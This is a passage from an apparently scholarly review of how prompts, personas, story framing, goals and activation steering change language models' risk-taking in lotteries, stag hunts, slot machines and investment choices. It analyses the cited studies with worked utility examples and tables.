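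The identity of the persona explained about 65% of the variation in offers for Google's Gemma 3, but less than 6% for the six other models in that test. Presenting the same payoffs as a currency trade had a broader effect, generally moving models towards keeping everything. Llama 4 Scout's offer fell from nearly half the pot in the plain game to zero. The model's role also mattered. Mistral Small 3.2 advised a player to offer about 6% of the pot, but offered about 51% when told to be that player.

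That last result matters for the cautious prompts of Wang and colleagues, because one asks the model to advise a conservative client and another asks it to be a retiree. If advising and acting can differ as much in a gamble as they do in the sharing game, these are two different instructions, and averaging their results hides the effect of each.

Some caution may also be hard to remove with a prompt. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse, and that this caution persists despite prompts. This is compatible with the wide swings in Wang and colleagues' tuned models, because a model can become much bolder when the prompt tells it to and still be more cautious than a differently trained model given the same prompt.

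In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measure how responsive a model's risk aversion is to prompting, which they call the manipulability of risk aversion. They compare models with human benchmarks in economic scenarios that vary gender, role and uncertainty. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite matched human behaviour in some respects but differed noticeably in others. Mazyaki and colleagues argue that a more responsive model represents people better because it can adopt the risk attitude of the person it acts for.

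This is right only if the model shifts by the right amount. Tuned Qwen would count as highly manipulable on the questionnaire, but an assistant that jumps from 22.7 to 44.6 would badly misrepresent a client who is slightly bolder than average.

### Whether the model only repeats the label

As in the stag hunt, a model could follow a risk instruction by matching words, without looking at the payoffs. This is especially a concern for the questionnaire, whose first item asks how the respondent's best friend would describe them as a risk-taker, with answers from a real gambler to a real risk avoider. A model that has just read "You are role-playing as a cautious, risk-averse investor" can copy the answer from its instructions.

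People who play a part do much the same, of course. An actor told to be a cautious investor also draws on a stereotype. What matters is whether the choices still depend on the payoffs in the way the attitude requires, and an extra term in the logistic choice rule makes the difference precise:

P(risky) = 1/(1 + exp(-(b(U_risky - U_safe) - c))).

An instruction that changes the model's risk attitude changes r, and so the two utilities, while one that works only as a label changes c, a fixed bias towards whichever option looks safe, regardless of the payoffs.

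On a single familiar gamble the two can look identical. Take a model that is risk-neutral (so that utility equals dollars), with b = 0.1 and c = 4. Offered an even chance of $100 or nothing, it is indifferent at a sure $10, exactly like an agent with r = 0.7 and no push. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten separates them. The agent with r = 0.7 is now indifferent at $100, while the model with the fixed push is indifferent at $460, close to the expected value of $500. (This assumes that b stays the same at higher stakes, which an experimenter would have to check.)

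A cleaner test offers a safe option that no attitude to risk could justify, such as a sure $45 against an even chance of $50 or $100. The gamble pays more whatever the outcome, so even an extremely risk-averse agent should prefer it. The ordinary logistic rule predicts that the sure $45 will be chosen less than half the time for any value of r. The model with c = 4 chooses it 73% of the time. For a risk-seeking label, the matching test is a sure $50 against an even chance of $40 or nothing.

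The existing results partly support the objection. Hartley and colleagues checked their descriptions with a 44-item personality questionnaire, and the openness description moved GPT-4o's openness score from 1 to 5, the entire range. The same description never made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains. A prompt can therefore change a questionnaire score fully but only partly change choices between sums of money. The re-test by Wang and colleagues also suggests this gap, since training on thousands of gambles changed questionnaire scores much less than one sentence did.

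However, the openness description never mentions risk, so the models that responded to it can't have been copying a risk label. They may have learned a less direct association, between openness and gambling, from text about people. Liu, Tang and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that models made reasonable choices for a given persona in simple settings and did worse in more complex ones. A model that only matched the label to an option would show this pattern, because complex problems often have no obviously safe option, but a model that understood the attitude and struggled with the calculation would show it too.

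Varying the strength of the instruction helps to show whether a model applies a risk attitude or responds only to the direction of the label. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes system prompts at seven levels, from an "absolute and unconditional preference for certainty" through "strong", "mild" and neutral to the corresponding levels of risk-seeking. Each prompt also contains a rule for when the model should override the preference. A model that responds only to the direction will make the same choices at "mild" and "strong", whereas one that applies the attitude should accept a smaller sure sum instead of a gamble when the preference for certainty is "strong" than when it is "mild". An instruction that states the degree as a percentage allows the same comparison.

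The gambles for such a test should avoid words like "safe" and "guaranteed", and many should offer no certain option, so that the model has to work out from the numbers which option is riskier. The experimenter could then estimate r from half the choices and test how well it predicts the other half. Wang and colleagues had suitable gambles in their lottery data, but they report the effect of the three tones only for the questionnaire, where the model can most easily copy the label.

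## Wording that never mentions risk: goals, circumstances and descriptions of objects

Prompts can set a goal, describe someone's finances or put the options in a story without mentioning risk. These prompts give the model no risk label to copy, and they are closer to ordinary use, since few people who ask a model about their savings begin by naming a risk attitude. But such wording may change the model's goal or its estimate of the odds, and either effect can look like a change in risk attitude.

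### Setting a goal in a losing game

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to bet on a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average (0.3 × 3 - 1 = -0.10). The model could stop at any time, and stopping immediately maximised expected value. One betting rule fixed every bet at $10, and the other let the model choose any amount from $5 to $100.

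The researchers assembled the prompts from five optional parts: an instruction to set a target amount and base decisions on it, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Including or leaving out each part produces 32 prompts. Six models each played 50 games with every combination of prompt and two betting rules, for a total of 19,200 games.

They also ran an investment game with a safe exit and three gambles, all of which lost money on average. In the version for the two models with public internals (Llama and Gemma), the riskiest gamble paid nine times the stake with 10% probability, and the least risky paid 1.8 times with 50% probability. These two gambles always had the same expected loss, so a model that moved from the least risky to the riskiest took on more uncertainty for no extra expected value. Here the prompts varied only the own-goal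 and maximise-reward parts.

| Model | Slot machine, fixed $10 bet | Slot machine, free bet | Investment, no goal | Investment, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
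| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The table gives the share of games that ended in bankruptcy. In the investment game, telling the model to set its own goal nearly doubled the average, from 19% to 36%. Almost all of the increase came from the four commercial models. The models also chose the riskiest gamble more often. Many GPT replies broke off before the final decision, so the GPT figures are unreliable, but in the complete replies from Claude and Gemini, the share choosing the riskiest gamble rose from 32% to 39%.

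Telling the models to maximise their reward made no difference to bankruptcies in the investment game but raised them in the slot machine. For Llama and Gemma with free bets, that instruction and telling them to set their own goal each raised the share of the balance bet per round by about five percentage points. The two games probably differ because the investment game states all the odds, whereas only a quarter of the slot-machine prompts give both the payout and the win rate. When the prompt doesn't show that the machine loses money, playing on could be a reasonable way to try to maximise reward.

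A target gives even a careful player a reason to bet, though Lee and colleagues treat the behaviour as irrational and compare it with the clinical signs of problem gambling. Suppose a model's goal is $200 and any smaller sum counts as failure. If it stops at $100, it fails. It succeeds about 25% of the time by betting $10 at a time, and more than 40% of the time by betting $50 at first and then whatever sum would reach the target in one win. Large bets are therefore the best plan for this goal, although they lose money on average. Utility now jumps at $200 instead of rising with every dollar, and no value of r in the CRRA formula produces that shape.

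This can't be the whole explanation, because a player who only wanted to reach the target would stop on reaching it. When the prompt asked models to set their own goal, they raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of games, sometimes after the balance had already reached the old target. They almost never raised a target without that prompt. These figures count only goals that the models stated outright.

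### How much the betting rule contributed

The fixed bet made bankruptcy almost impossible, so the free-bet column of the table is not a fair measure of how much freedom affects risk-taking. A player who starts with $100 and bets $10 has to lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and under that rule the models played only two to nine rounds on average. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with three of the commercial models. One group had to bet a set amount, from $10 to $70, and the other could bet anything up to that amount. The free group still went bankrupt more often at every amount, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

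A further test on Llama 3.1 8B separated the freedom to choose a bet from the freedom to change it. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when it had to bet $70, and in 5% when it chose its own bet once, up to $70, and had to keep to it. When it could choose again every round, it went bankrupt in 85% of games, even though the average bet fell from $68 to $31. Raising the limit to $100 changed little.

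The freedom to revise its bet mattered because it kept the model playing. With a compulsory $70 bet, Llama usually quit after its first loss, but when it could revise the bet, it always kept playing, for about 16 rounds on average. Anyone who plays a losing machine long enough goes broke, even with small bets. Bankruptcy therefore reflects persistence as well as boldness, and a prompt that raises the bankruptcy rate may have changed only when the model stops. For Llama, the own-goal instruction added about four percentage points in the investment game, while the freedom to revise the bet added 80 percentage points in the slot machine game. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but researchers who changed the wording and the rule together could easily attribute the rule's effect to the wording.

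Longer prompts also went with more bankruptcies. In the four models for which Lee and colleagues report this analysis, free-bet bankruptcies rose from 11.5% with none of the five optional parts to 59% with all of them. Among prompts with the same number of parts, those that gave both the payout and the win rate had five to eight percentage points fewer bankruptcies. Without that adjustment they appeared to do worse, because they tended to be longer. Telling the models outright that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best worked much better, cutting free-bet bankruptcies from 82% to 47% for Llama and from 32% to 2% for Gemini.

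### Wealth and occupation

A prompt can also describe the gambler's circumstances. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a slot machine as a rich, a middle-income or a poor person. The machine paid double on a win, and the model was not told the chance of winning. Out of a possible 50 rounds, the rich persona lasted 1.1 on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. The decision to stop counts as a round, so the rich persona's 166 rounds over 150 sessions included only 16 bets.

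Dubedy suggests that the model reproduces Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. On this reading, a poor person already feels behind and so keeps gambling. But the prompts do mention risk, which allows a simpler explanation. The rich persona's goal was to "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk", and the poor persona's was to "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation". A model that followed these goals and ignored the money would produce the same ordering.

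The starting balance also differed, from $50 for the poor persona to $10,000 for the rich one. Testing each of the three balances with each of the three goals would take nine prompts and show whether the balance or the goal matters. Dubedy acknowledges the problem with the balances and that the model may be completing a stereotype.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* comes closer to isolating wealth. In its St. Petersburg game, where the prize doubles with each toss, the researchers added only a sentence such as "You totally have 100 dollars now", or the same sentence with 10000. If r = 1 applies to total wealth, an agent with $100 would pay about $8 to play, and one with $10,000 would pay about $14. A hundredfold increase in wealth should therefore raise the bid only a little.

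Only five of the 28 models behaved this way. Ten raised their bids weakly or not at all. The other 13 offered all or nearly all they had, or named an infinite sum. When a model offers all or nearly all it has, its bid depends heavily on the stated wealth, but as a spending limit and not as a reason to be more or less cautious.

Occupation had even less consistent effects. The prompts described the player as a sorter of agricultural products, a registered nurse or a manager of computer systems, all in Washington, where average pay for these jobs ranges from about $37,000 to $235,000. Only four models at a temperature of zero, and six at 0.7, bid more as the nurse than as the sorter and still more as the manager. This is a strict test, since a model that bid $10 as the sorter and $20 in each of the other jobs would fail it. Even so, most models did not infer an income from the job and bid accordingly.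 The phrase "Imagine you are a human" also had little effect. At a temperature of zero, it lowered the bid in 32 of 140 comparisons, raised it in 22 and left it unchanged in 86.

These weak effects make it more likely that Dubedy's goal sentences, rather than the personas' wealth, caused most of the difference between 1.1 and 37.4 rounds. But GPT-4.1 was not among the 28 models, and making a single bid is a different task from playing a long session at a machine.

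### The same odds in different stories

The story in a prompt can change a model's choices even when the prompt states all the odds. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, wrote seven scenarios, each with a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option of equal expected value. In the championship game scenario, for example, a coach can choose half a point for certain, an even chance of one point or a 25% chance of two points. Each scenario had one version about gains and one about losses. Five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each version 25 times.

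| Scenario | Safe option, gain version | Safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |

Prospect theory predicts a lower figure in the right-hand column. The championship game and the military scenarios fit this prediction, the merger and the trade route show little effect, and the career change shows the opposite effect. The models chose the safe option in the gain version of the border dispute much less often when it was translated into French. The championship game shows by far the largest effect, although Payne's abstract describes the effects as far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same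 choices in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared.

Two versions of a story can differ in more than mood even when the options have equal expected values. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left. A certain half point wins the title, while the other options win it only 50% or 25% of the time, so a coach who wants the title should play safe. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and half a point is useless. None of the listed options makes up 15 points, but the all-out attack is the only one that looks like a way back. As with the $200 target, a player with one fixed aim would switch from caution to boldness without any change in attitude to risk.

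The names of the options may add to this. In the military scenarios the riskiest option was called "ESCALATE", and the models almost never chose it. They may have been avoiding the variance or the war. (Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who benefits from a gamble and how much is at stake, which likewise alters the story around the numbers.)

### What the names "stag" and "hare" bring with them

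The same doubt applies to Justus and Baber's grid experiment, where a model could answer from memorized textbook accounts of "stag" and "hare" without using the payoffs in the prompt.

Models do rely on such memories in related games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that solved textbook games perfectly by recalling which action goes with which name, but did much worse on newly generated games. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered its success further, from 34% to 10% on games with two actions per player.

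The clearest evidence on renaming comes from *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026). Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with the actions named "Cooperate" and "Defect". When asked to answer without reasoning, they cooperated in every round, although defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round whatever the other player does. They kept cooperating when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but no longer cooperated in every round when neutral labels replaced the two action names.

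A model can therefore seem unable to respond to payoffs when it is responding to a word. This matters for claims about ceilings, because a model that answers "Stag" to every prompt may also be responding to the name. However, the renaming test used the prisoner's dilemma, where one of the names has an obvious moral appeal. "Stag" has no such appeal, so its effect could well be weaker.

Neutral names also don't make a model calculate well. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral wording. The best of their four models came close to an equilibrium (an outcome in which neither player gains by switching alone) in 42% of the games, and Llama-3-70B did so in none. Some models may have little basis for choosing without the familiar words.

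Removing the story changes behaviour for another reason. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presented the same conflicts to 14 models with and without explicit payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, adding payoffs to the story raised equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and cut choices that were best for the group by 10.6. When given only the payoffs, the vast majority of models chose the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. A bare table of numbers may prompt a model to pursue its own payoff, so it can't serve as a neutral baseline.

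### One layout in three versions

A test of the names in the grid stag hunt could describe one layout in three ways. The first keeps "stag" and "hare", the second uses letters for the targets, such as K and T, and the third uses a new story with the same distances and payoffs. For example, two technicians might repair a pump, which takes both of them and earns each 5 points, or replace a lamp, which either can do alone for 1 point. All three versions should state that a player who goes for the joint target alone gets 0, which the original prompt left out.

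*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) counts such versions as the same game exactly when the action names can be translated one-to-one so that every combination of the two players' actions gives each player the same payoff as before. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ translate the names of the first and second player's actions, the new payoff u′ must match the original payoff u, so that u′(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = u(a₁, a₂) for each player and every pair of actions.

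The experimenter would run each version with and without the instruction "You are risk averse" and compare how much the instruction raises the probability of the solo target (the hare, or the letter or lamp that replaces it). Comparing these increases is better than comparing the final choices, because the names may also change what the model chooses without the instruction. If the instruction raised the probability from 20% to 90% for the hare but only from 20% to 30% for the letter, most of its effect would depend on the name.

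| Where the instruction raises the solo target | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| In all three versions, by similar amounts | The model finds the risk in the rules and payoffs |
| Only with "stag" and "hare" | The model has learned which animal goes with caution |
| With the animals and the technicians, but not the letters | The model needs a story, or the new story has its own obviously cautious option |
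| With the letters and the technicians, but not the animals | A memorised answer to the stag hunt outweighs the instruction |
| In none of them | The names are not the obstacle |

The fourth pattern would be the most interesting for the ceiling that Justus and Baber reported, because it would mean that a new description alone could restore the response. In the last pattern, the problem could be the instruction, the model or a scale that has already reached its limit.

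The letters used to name actions can affect which action a model chooses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models favoured the action named A, even when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The experimenter should therefore call the joint target K in half of the prompts and T in the other half, and average the results.

The new story has a different weakness, because the model may recognise the original game in it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of simple games such as tic-tac-toe while keeping every possible line of play, and the models often named the original game in summaries of their reasoning. A model that recognises a stag hunt in the story of the pump and the lamp can still use what it remembers about stag hunts, and similar results across the three versions would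 then prove little.

A fourth version could detect this. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) retells classic games under new names, as above, but also changes the payoffs so that the familiar choice is no longer the best one. In the stag hunt, the experimenter could keep the animals but raise the value of the hare from 1 point to 6. The hare would then be the better choice whatever the partner did and whatever the player's attitude to risk. A model that still answered "Stag" would be repeating the textbook answer without taking the new payoffs into account.

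### When a new story changes what the model expects of its partner

Rewriting the story also has a drawback, because the story implies what sort of partner the model has. An early study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. It combined four games, including the stag hunt, with five settings, such as a meeting of two chief executives or a chat between friends seeking a compromise, and ran each combination 300 times. The friends setting raised cooperation in nearly every game.

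Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read the individual rates off the published charts, so the figures are approximate. In the stag hunt, GPT-4 made the choice that corresponds to the stag 82% of the time when the game was between chief executives and nearly 100% of the time when it was between friends. The rate rose from 57% to 100% for LLaMa-2 and from 17% to 34% for GPT-3.5. All three models are long out of date, but such a shift is still hard to interpret.

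A model could switch from hare to stag because it trusts a friend more than an executive, without any change in its attitude to risk. At the payoffs used by Justus and Baber, an agent with r = 0.5 chooses stag only if it sees at least about a 45% chance that its partner will join. If it put that chance at 40% for an executive and 60% for a friend, it would choose hare with the executive and stag with the friend.

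Trust can't fully explain these results, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated with a fellow executive but cooperated with a friend 99% of the time. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, so a player who wanted only points would defect no matter how much it trusted the partner. The friends setting must also have changed what GPT-4 was aiming for, or led it to disregard the payoffs. Lorè and Heydari found that it wrote about the value of a lasting relationship, although this contradicted the game descriptions.

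A single sentence about the rules can also undermine trust. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player stag hunt in which each player earns 10 points if all four hunt the stag, 3 for hunting a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag when any other player does not. A risk-neutral player should hunt the stag only if the chance that all three others will join is above 30%. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to join, so a small loss of confidence can change the player's choice.

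Before choosing, each player sent the others a one-word message. In one condition, the players saw messages from only two of the other three, and the prompt told them so. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the players, all four hunted the stag in 100% of rounds. The payoffs and visible messages were the same in both conditions. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that telling the models about the hidden messages made them more cautious about the intentions of the players they couldn't hear from. However, the prompt that didn't mention the hidden messages also left out the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning them.

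For the three-version test, the experimenter could ask the model separately how likely its partner is to join, and check whether the answer differs between the animals, the letters and the technicians. The model's stated estimate may not be the one that guides its choice. A stricter control replaces the partner's decision with a stated probability, such as a coin toss that decides whether Purple joins. The joint target is then an ordinary gamble on 5 points or nothing. If the versions still produce different choices, expectations about the partner are not the reason. If the difference disappears, the new description had changed the model's trust in its partner and not its attitude to risk.

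## Why small changes in an instruction can produce abrupt changes in choice

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that give the degree of a risk attitude as a percentage. The model's choices changed in jumps instead of becoming slightly more cautious with each slightly stronger instruction, which suggests that the model doesn't take on a risk attitude by degrees.

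### Asking for 10%, 20% or 30% more risk aversion

Most of their experiments use Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with 9 billion parameters. The prompt offers two investments. Option 1 is a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and is described as "higher risk, potentially higher return". Option 2 is US government bonds (Treasuries), described as "low risk, low return". The model must answer with only the option number. The researchers then add an instruction to be more risk-averse than the model's baseline by 10%, 20%, 30% and so on.

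The experiment measured the probability of each answer directly, so it could have detected a shift too small to change the answer. But the probability of choosing Treasuries rose abruptly. The same happened when the choice was between a technology startup and a municipal bond fund.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the jumps appeared because the steps were too coarse or the model too small. They asked for changes between -10% and 10%, in steps as small as one percentage point, and repeated the test with GPT-5.5, a much larger model from OpenAI. The jumps persisted in both models and with both pairs of investments.

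### Strengthening one feature and leaving the prompt alone

For comparison, the researchers used activation steering to make Gemma more risk-averse without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer of the network passes a long list of numbers, the model's internal state, to the next layer. Each number contributes to many concepts, so changing just one would have no clear meaning.

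A sparse autoencoder helps to separate the concepts. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the internal state as a much longer list of numbers and then reconstructs the original from it. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises entries other than zero, so only a few entries are active for any text. The entries, called features, tend to correspond to single concepts. Chen and colleagues used an existing autoencoder from Google DeepMind with 131,072 features. To find those related to finance, they had a language model write short phrases on 46 economic topics and recorded which features became active, which left 7,278. From those associated with risk aversion, they chose one that a public database labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

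Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern of numbers it adds to the internal state when it is active. Steering adds more of that pattern:

h′ = h + s × d.

Here h is the internal state, d is the feature's direction and s is the strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual from the changed state h′. As s increased, the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly.

The smoothness is partly built in, however, because for these choices the researchers picked values of s to aim for equal steps in probability. At a setting of 50%, the target is halfway between the starting probability and certainty, so a model that starts at 40% should reach 70%. The actual probabilities could miss these targets, but the percentages in the prompt were not calibrated to probability at all. Also, s can take any value, and a small enough change in it will always produce a small change in the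 output, whereas wording changes in discrete steps, such as from "2% more risk-averse" to "3% more risk-averse".

A task about optimism gives a fairer comparison, because the researchers used fixed strengths rather than choosing strengths to produce a particular probability. Gemma classified news alerts about American companies as positive or negative for the share price. The table gives the proportion of alerts it classified as positive.

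| Strength | Steering a positive-sentiment feature | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| -100 | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| -50 | 61.6% | 0.2% |
| -30 | 64.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 30 | 70.2% | 84.8% |
| 50 | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| 100 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

Strength is a multiplier in the feature column and a percentage in the prompt column, so the rows can't be compared directly. But within the prompt column, the percentage hardly matters. Asking Gemma to be 30% more negative nearly eliminated positive answers, so asking for 100% could do little more. The change may be this abrupt partly because "negative" was also one of the two answers, so the model could follow the instruction by repeating the word.

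Steering also transferred more easily. Steering strengths the researchers set on one version of the investment prompt produced nearly the same response on two reworded versions.

### Side effects of the instruction

When Chen and colleagues told Gemma to be 100% more risk-averse, the autoencoder showed that the features for risk aversion increased most. Features for several other financial topics also changed, including passive investing and beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market. The largest of these other changes was about half the size of the increase in risk aversion.

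An active feature doesn't necessarily affect the answer, and a sentence about risk would also make a human reader think of related financial ideas. So the researchers also tested choices in which risk attitude should make no difference. In one, Project Alpha has a net present value (the value today of all its future payments, minus its costs) of $12 million, Project Beta has one of $7 million, and the prompt states that both carry exactly the same risk. Gemma chose Alpha at every strength tested when the feature was strengthened, but with the instruction in the prompt, it switched to Beta once the percentage was high enough.

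No degree of risk aversion can justify giving up $5 million for nothing. We would expect this error if the instruction works as a label and pushes the model towards whichever option looks modest. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the side effects, because the features for capital budgeting and the cost of capital became weaker while those for beta and hedging became stronger. These changes accompanied the error, but the researchers did not show that the changes caused it.

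A second question asked whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates go up. They fall, but Gemma could get this wrong when the prompt told it to be less risk-averse. The order of the options may have contributed to both errors. The cautious option is number 2 in all the investment prompts. The worse project is also number 2, and the wrong answer about bonds is number 1. If Gemma simply associated caution with option 2, it would make both mistakes, and swapping the options would test this.

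Instructions about risk also distort choices in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever their attitude to risk. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that an instruction to be risk-averse nevertheless increased the average underbid from 2.67 to 4.71, while an instruction to be risk-seeking led Claude to overbid by 8.40.

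### How a small change in utility can flip a choice

The logistic choice rule shows one way in which jumps can arise. Suppose an instruction changes the utility of the risky option, minus that of the safe one, from -0.1 to 0.1. If b, the sensitivity to differences in utility, is 5, then the probability of the risky choice before and after is:

1/(1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.38 and 1/(1 + exp(-0.5)) = 0.62.

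If b is 100, the exponents become 10 and -10, and the probability goes from 0.00005 to 0.99995. The attitude has changed by the same small amount in both cases, but in the second case the choice has reversed almost completely. (An instruction to be more risk-averse would run through the same numbers in the opposite direction.)

At a temperature of zero, the answer depends only on the sign of b, so changing b from -0.001 to 0.001 flips the answer. This can explain sudden changes in studies that record only the answers, such as Justus and Baber's. It can't explain the jumps in the Brain Scan study, because those appear in the probabilities.

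A steep curve could explain the jumps, but the results with finer steps count somewhat against this explanation. Suppose the curve's steepness, b, is 100 and each percentage point in the instruction lowers the utility difference by 0.01. A ten-point step from 0.05 to -0.05 then cuts the probability of the risky choice from 0.99 to 0.01, which looks like a jump. With one-point steps over the same range, the probability falls gradually, starting 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27. Since the jumps persisted with one-point steps, the curve would have to be much steeper than this, which is possible. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits a similar parameter to models' choices and uses a value of about 1,000 to represent a near-perfect maximiser, although such values depend on the units of utility.

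Alternatively, the attitude itself may change in steps because the model treats several wordings as the same instruction. There is evidence of this outside the study of risk. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to change how much of their time architects spend on innovation, using ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". These produced only five median allocations. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, but "moderately" led to only 45%. When the prompt gave a current allocation of 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Yet when Tabach asked for an exact allocation, the model set that number.

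If words about risk work in a similar way, replacing "slightly" with "somewhat" may not change a model's choices, while the next stronger word may change them a great deal. Either mechanism could produce jumps, and the two could operate together, but neither has been proven to cause the jumps in Gemma or GPT-5.5.

### Whether a percentage of risk aversion means anything

An exact number helped in Tabach's task because a percentage of someone's time has a clear meaning, whereas "30% more risk-averse" does not. For example, an agent with r = 0.2 values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $42, which is $8 less than the gamble's expected value. There are at least three ways to make this agent 30% more risk-averse.

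| What rises or falls by 30% | New value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| r rises from 0.2 to 0.26 | about $39 |
| The $8 it gives up to avoid risk rises to just over $10 | about $40 |
| The $42 certainty equivalent falls | about $29 |

Offered the gamble or a sure $35, the agent would gamble under the first two readings and take the money under the third. The first two readings change nothing for a risk-neutral agent, because 30% more than zero is still zero. This is a practical problem, since most of the models Hartley and colleagues tested were almost exactly risk-neutral without a personality description.

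The investment prompt is also vague, because it gives no expected returns and no measure of how much either investment might lose. Even an agent with a known r could not work out the right choice, so there is no correct curve against which to judge the jumps. A single jump may even be correct. An investor who must put everything into one of two assets, and who always picks the one with the higher utility, will hold shares up to some level of risk aversion and bonds beyond it. A researcher needs gradual change to fine-tune a simulated investor, but a consistent investor facing this question would not show it.

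The steering strength isn't a natural unit either. *Persona Dosing* (2026) points out that a steering coefficient has no behavioural meaning until someone measures its effect. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating s against the choice probability. In principle, a researcher could also measure the effect of each percentage and keep those that produce the desired behaviour, but if the response has only two or three levels, there will be few behaviours to choose from.

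Some numerical instructions have gradual effects. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, a 2025 paper, reports that when a prompt assigned numbers to personality traits, questionnaire scores rose roughly in proportion, with correlations mostly above 0.85. This works for a questionnaire because the model can translate the assigned number directly into a point on the answer scale, but a choice between two investments has no middle answer.

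### Stating a price or a formula

A prompt can avoid the ambiguity by saying what the agent would do. *Engineering Simplicity* defines risk neutrality by telling the model that it would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. A lower price can express a degree of risk aversion, with $2.50 corresponding to r = 0.5 under CRRA utility. This gives the instruction a definite meaning, though the model still has to generalise from one gamble to others.

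A utility formula covers every gamble at once. The closest test is in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, where the system prompt describes a risk-averse character and gives its utility function:

u(x) = -exp(-0.01x), with x in dollars.

This is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which adding the same sum to every payoff leaves the choices unchanged. An agent with this utility function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it should choose the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. All four models in the study, from the Qwen and Gemma families, readily followed such prompts.

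That doesn't show they used the formula. The prompts also contained several sentences in plain words, including "I am risk-averse", and many test questions had one option that was clearly too reckless or too timid. A model could do well on those just by being moderately cautious. A better test would change only the number in the formula. With 0.02 in place of 0.01, the $100 gamble is worth about $28, so a model offered a sure $33 should switch from gambling to taking the money.

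The formula's effect also depends heavily on the size of the payoffs. An agent with the 0.01 version would rather have a sure $70 than an even chance of $10,000. In the stag hunt, the same agent would value an even chance of 5 points at 2.47, almost the full expected value of 2.5. Pasting this formula into Justus and Baber's prompt would therefore specify a nearly risk-neutral player, and an experimenter who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model had failed to follow it.

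### Stating a minimum probability

A simpler instruction for the stag hunt is to set a minimum acceptable probability, such as hunting the stag only if the model thinks the partner is at least 45% likely to join. Under CRRA utility the threshold is (1/5)^(1-r), which is about 45% for r = 0.5. The rule is clear, but it fits only this game. A model that applied it to gambles in general would reject a 40% chance of a million dollars in favour of a sure dollar.

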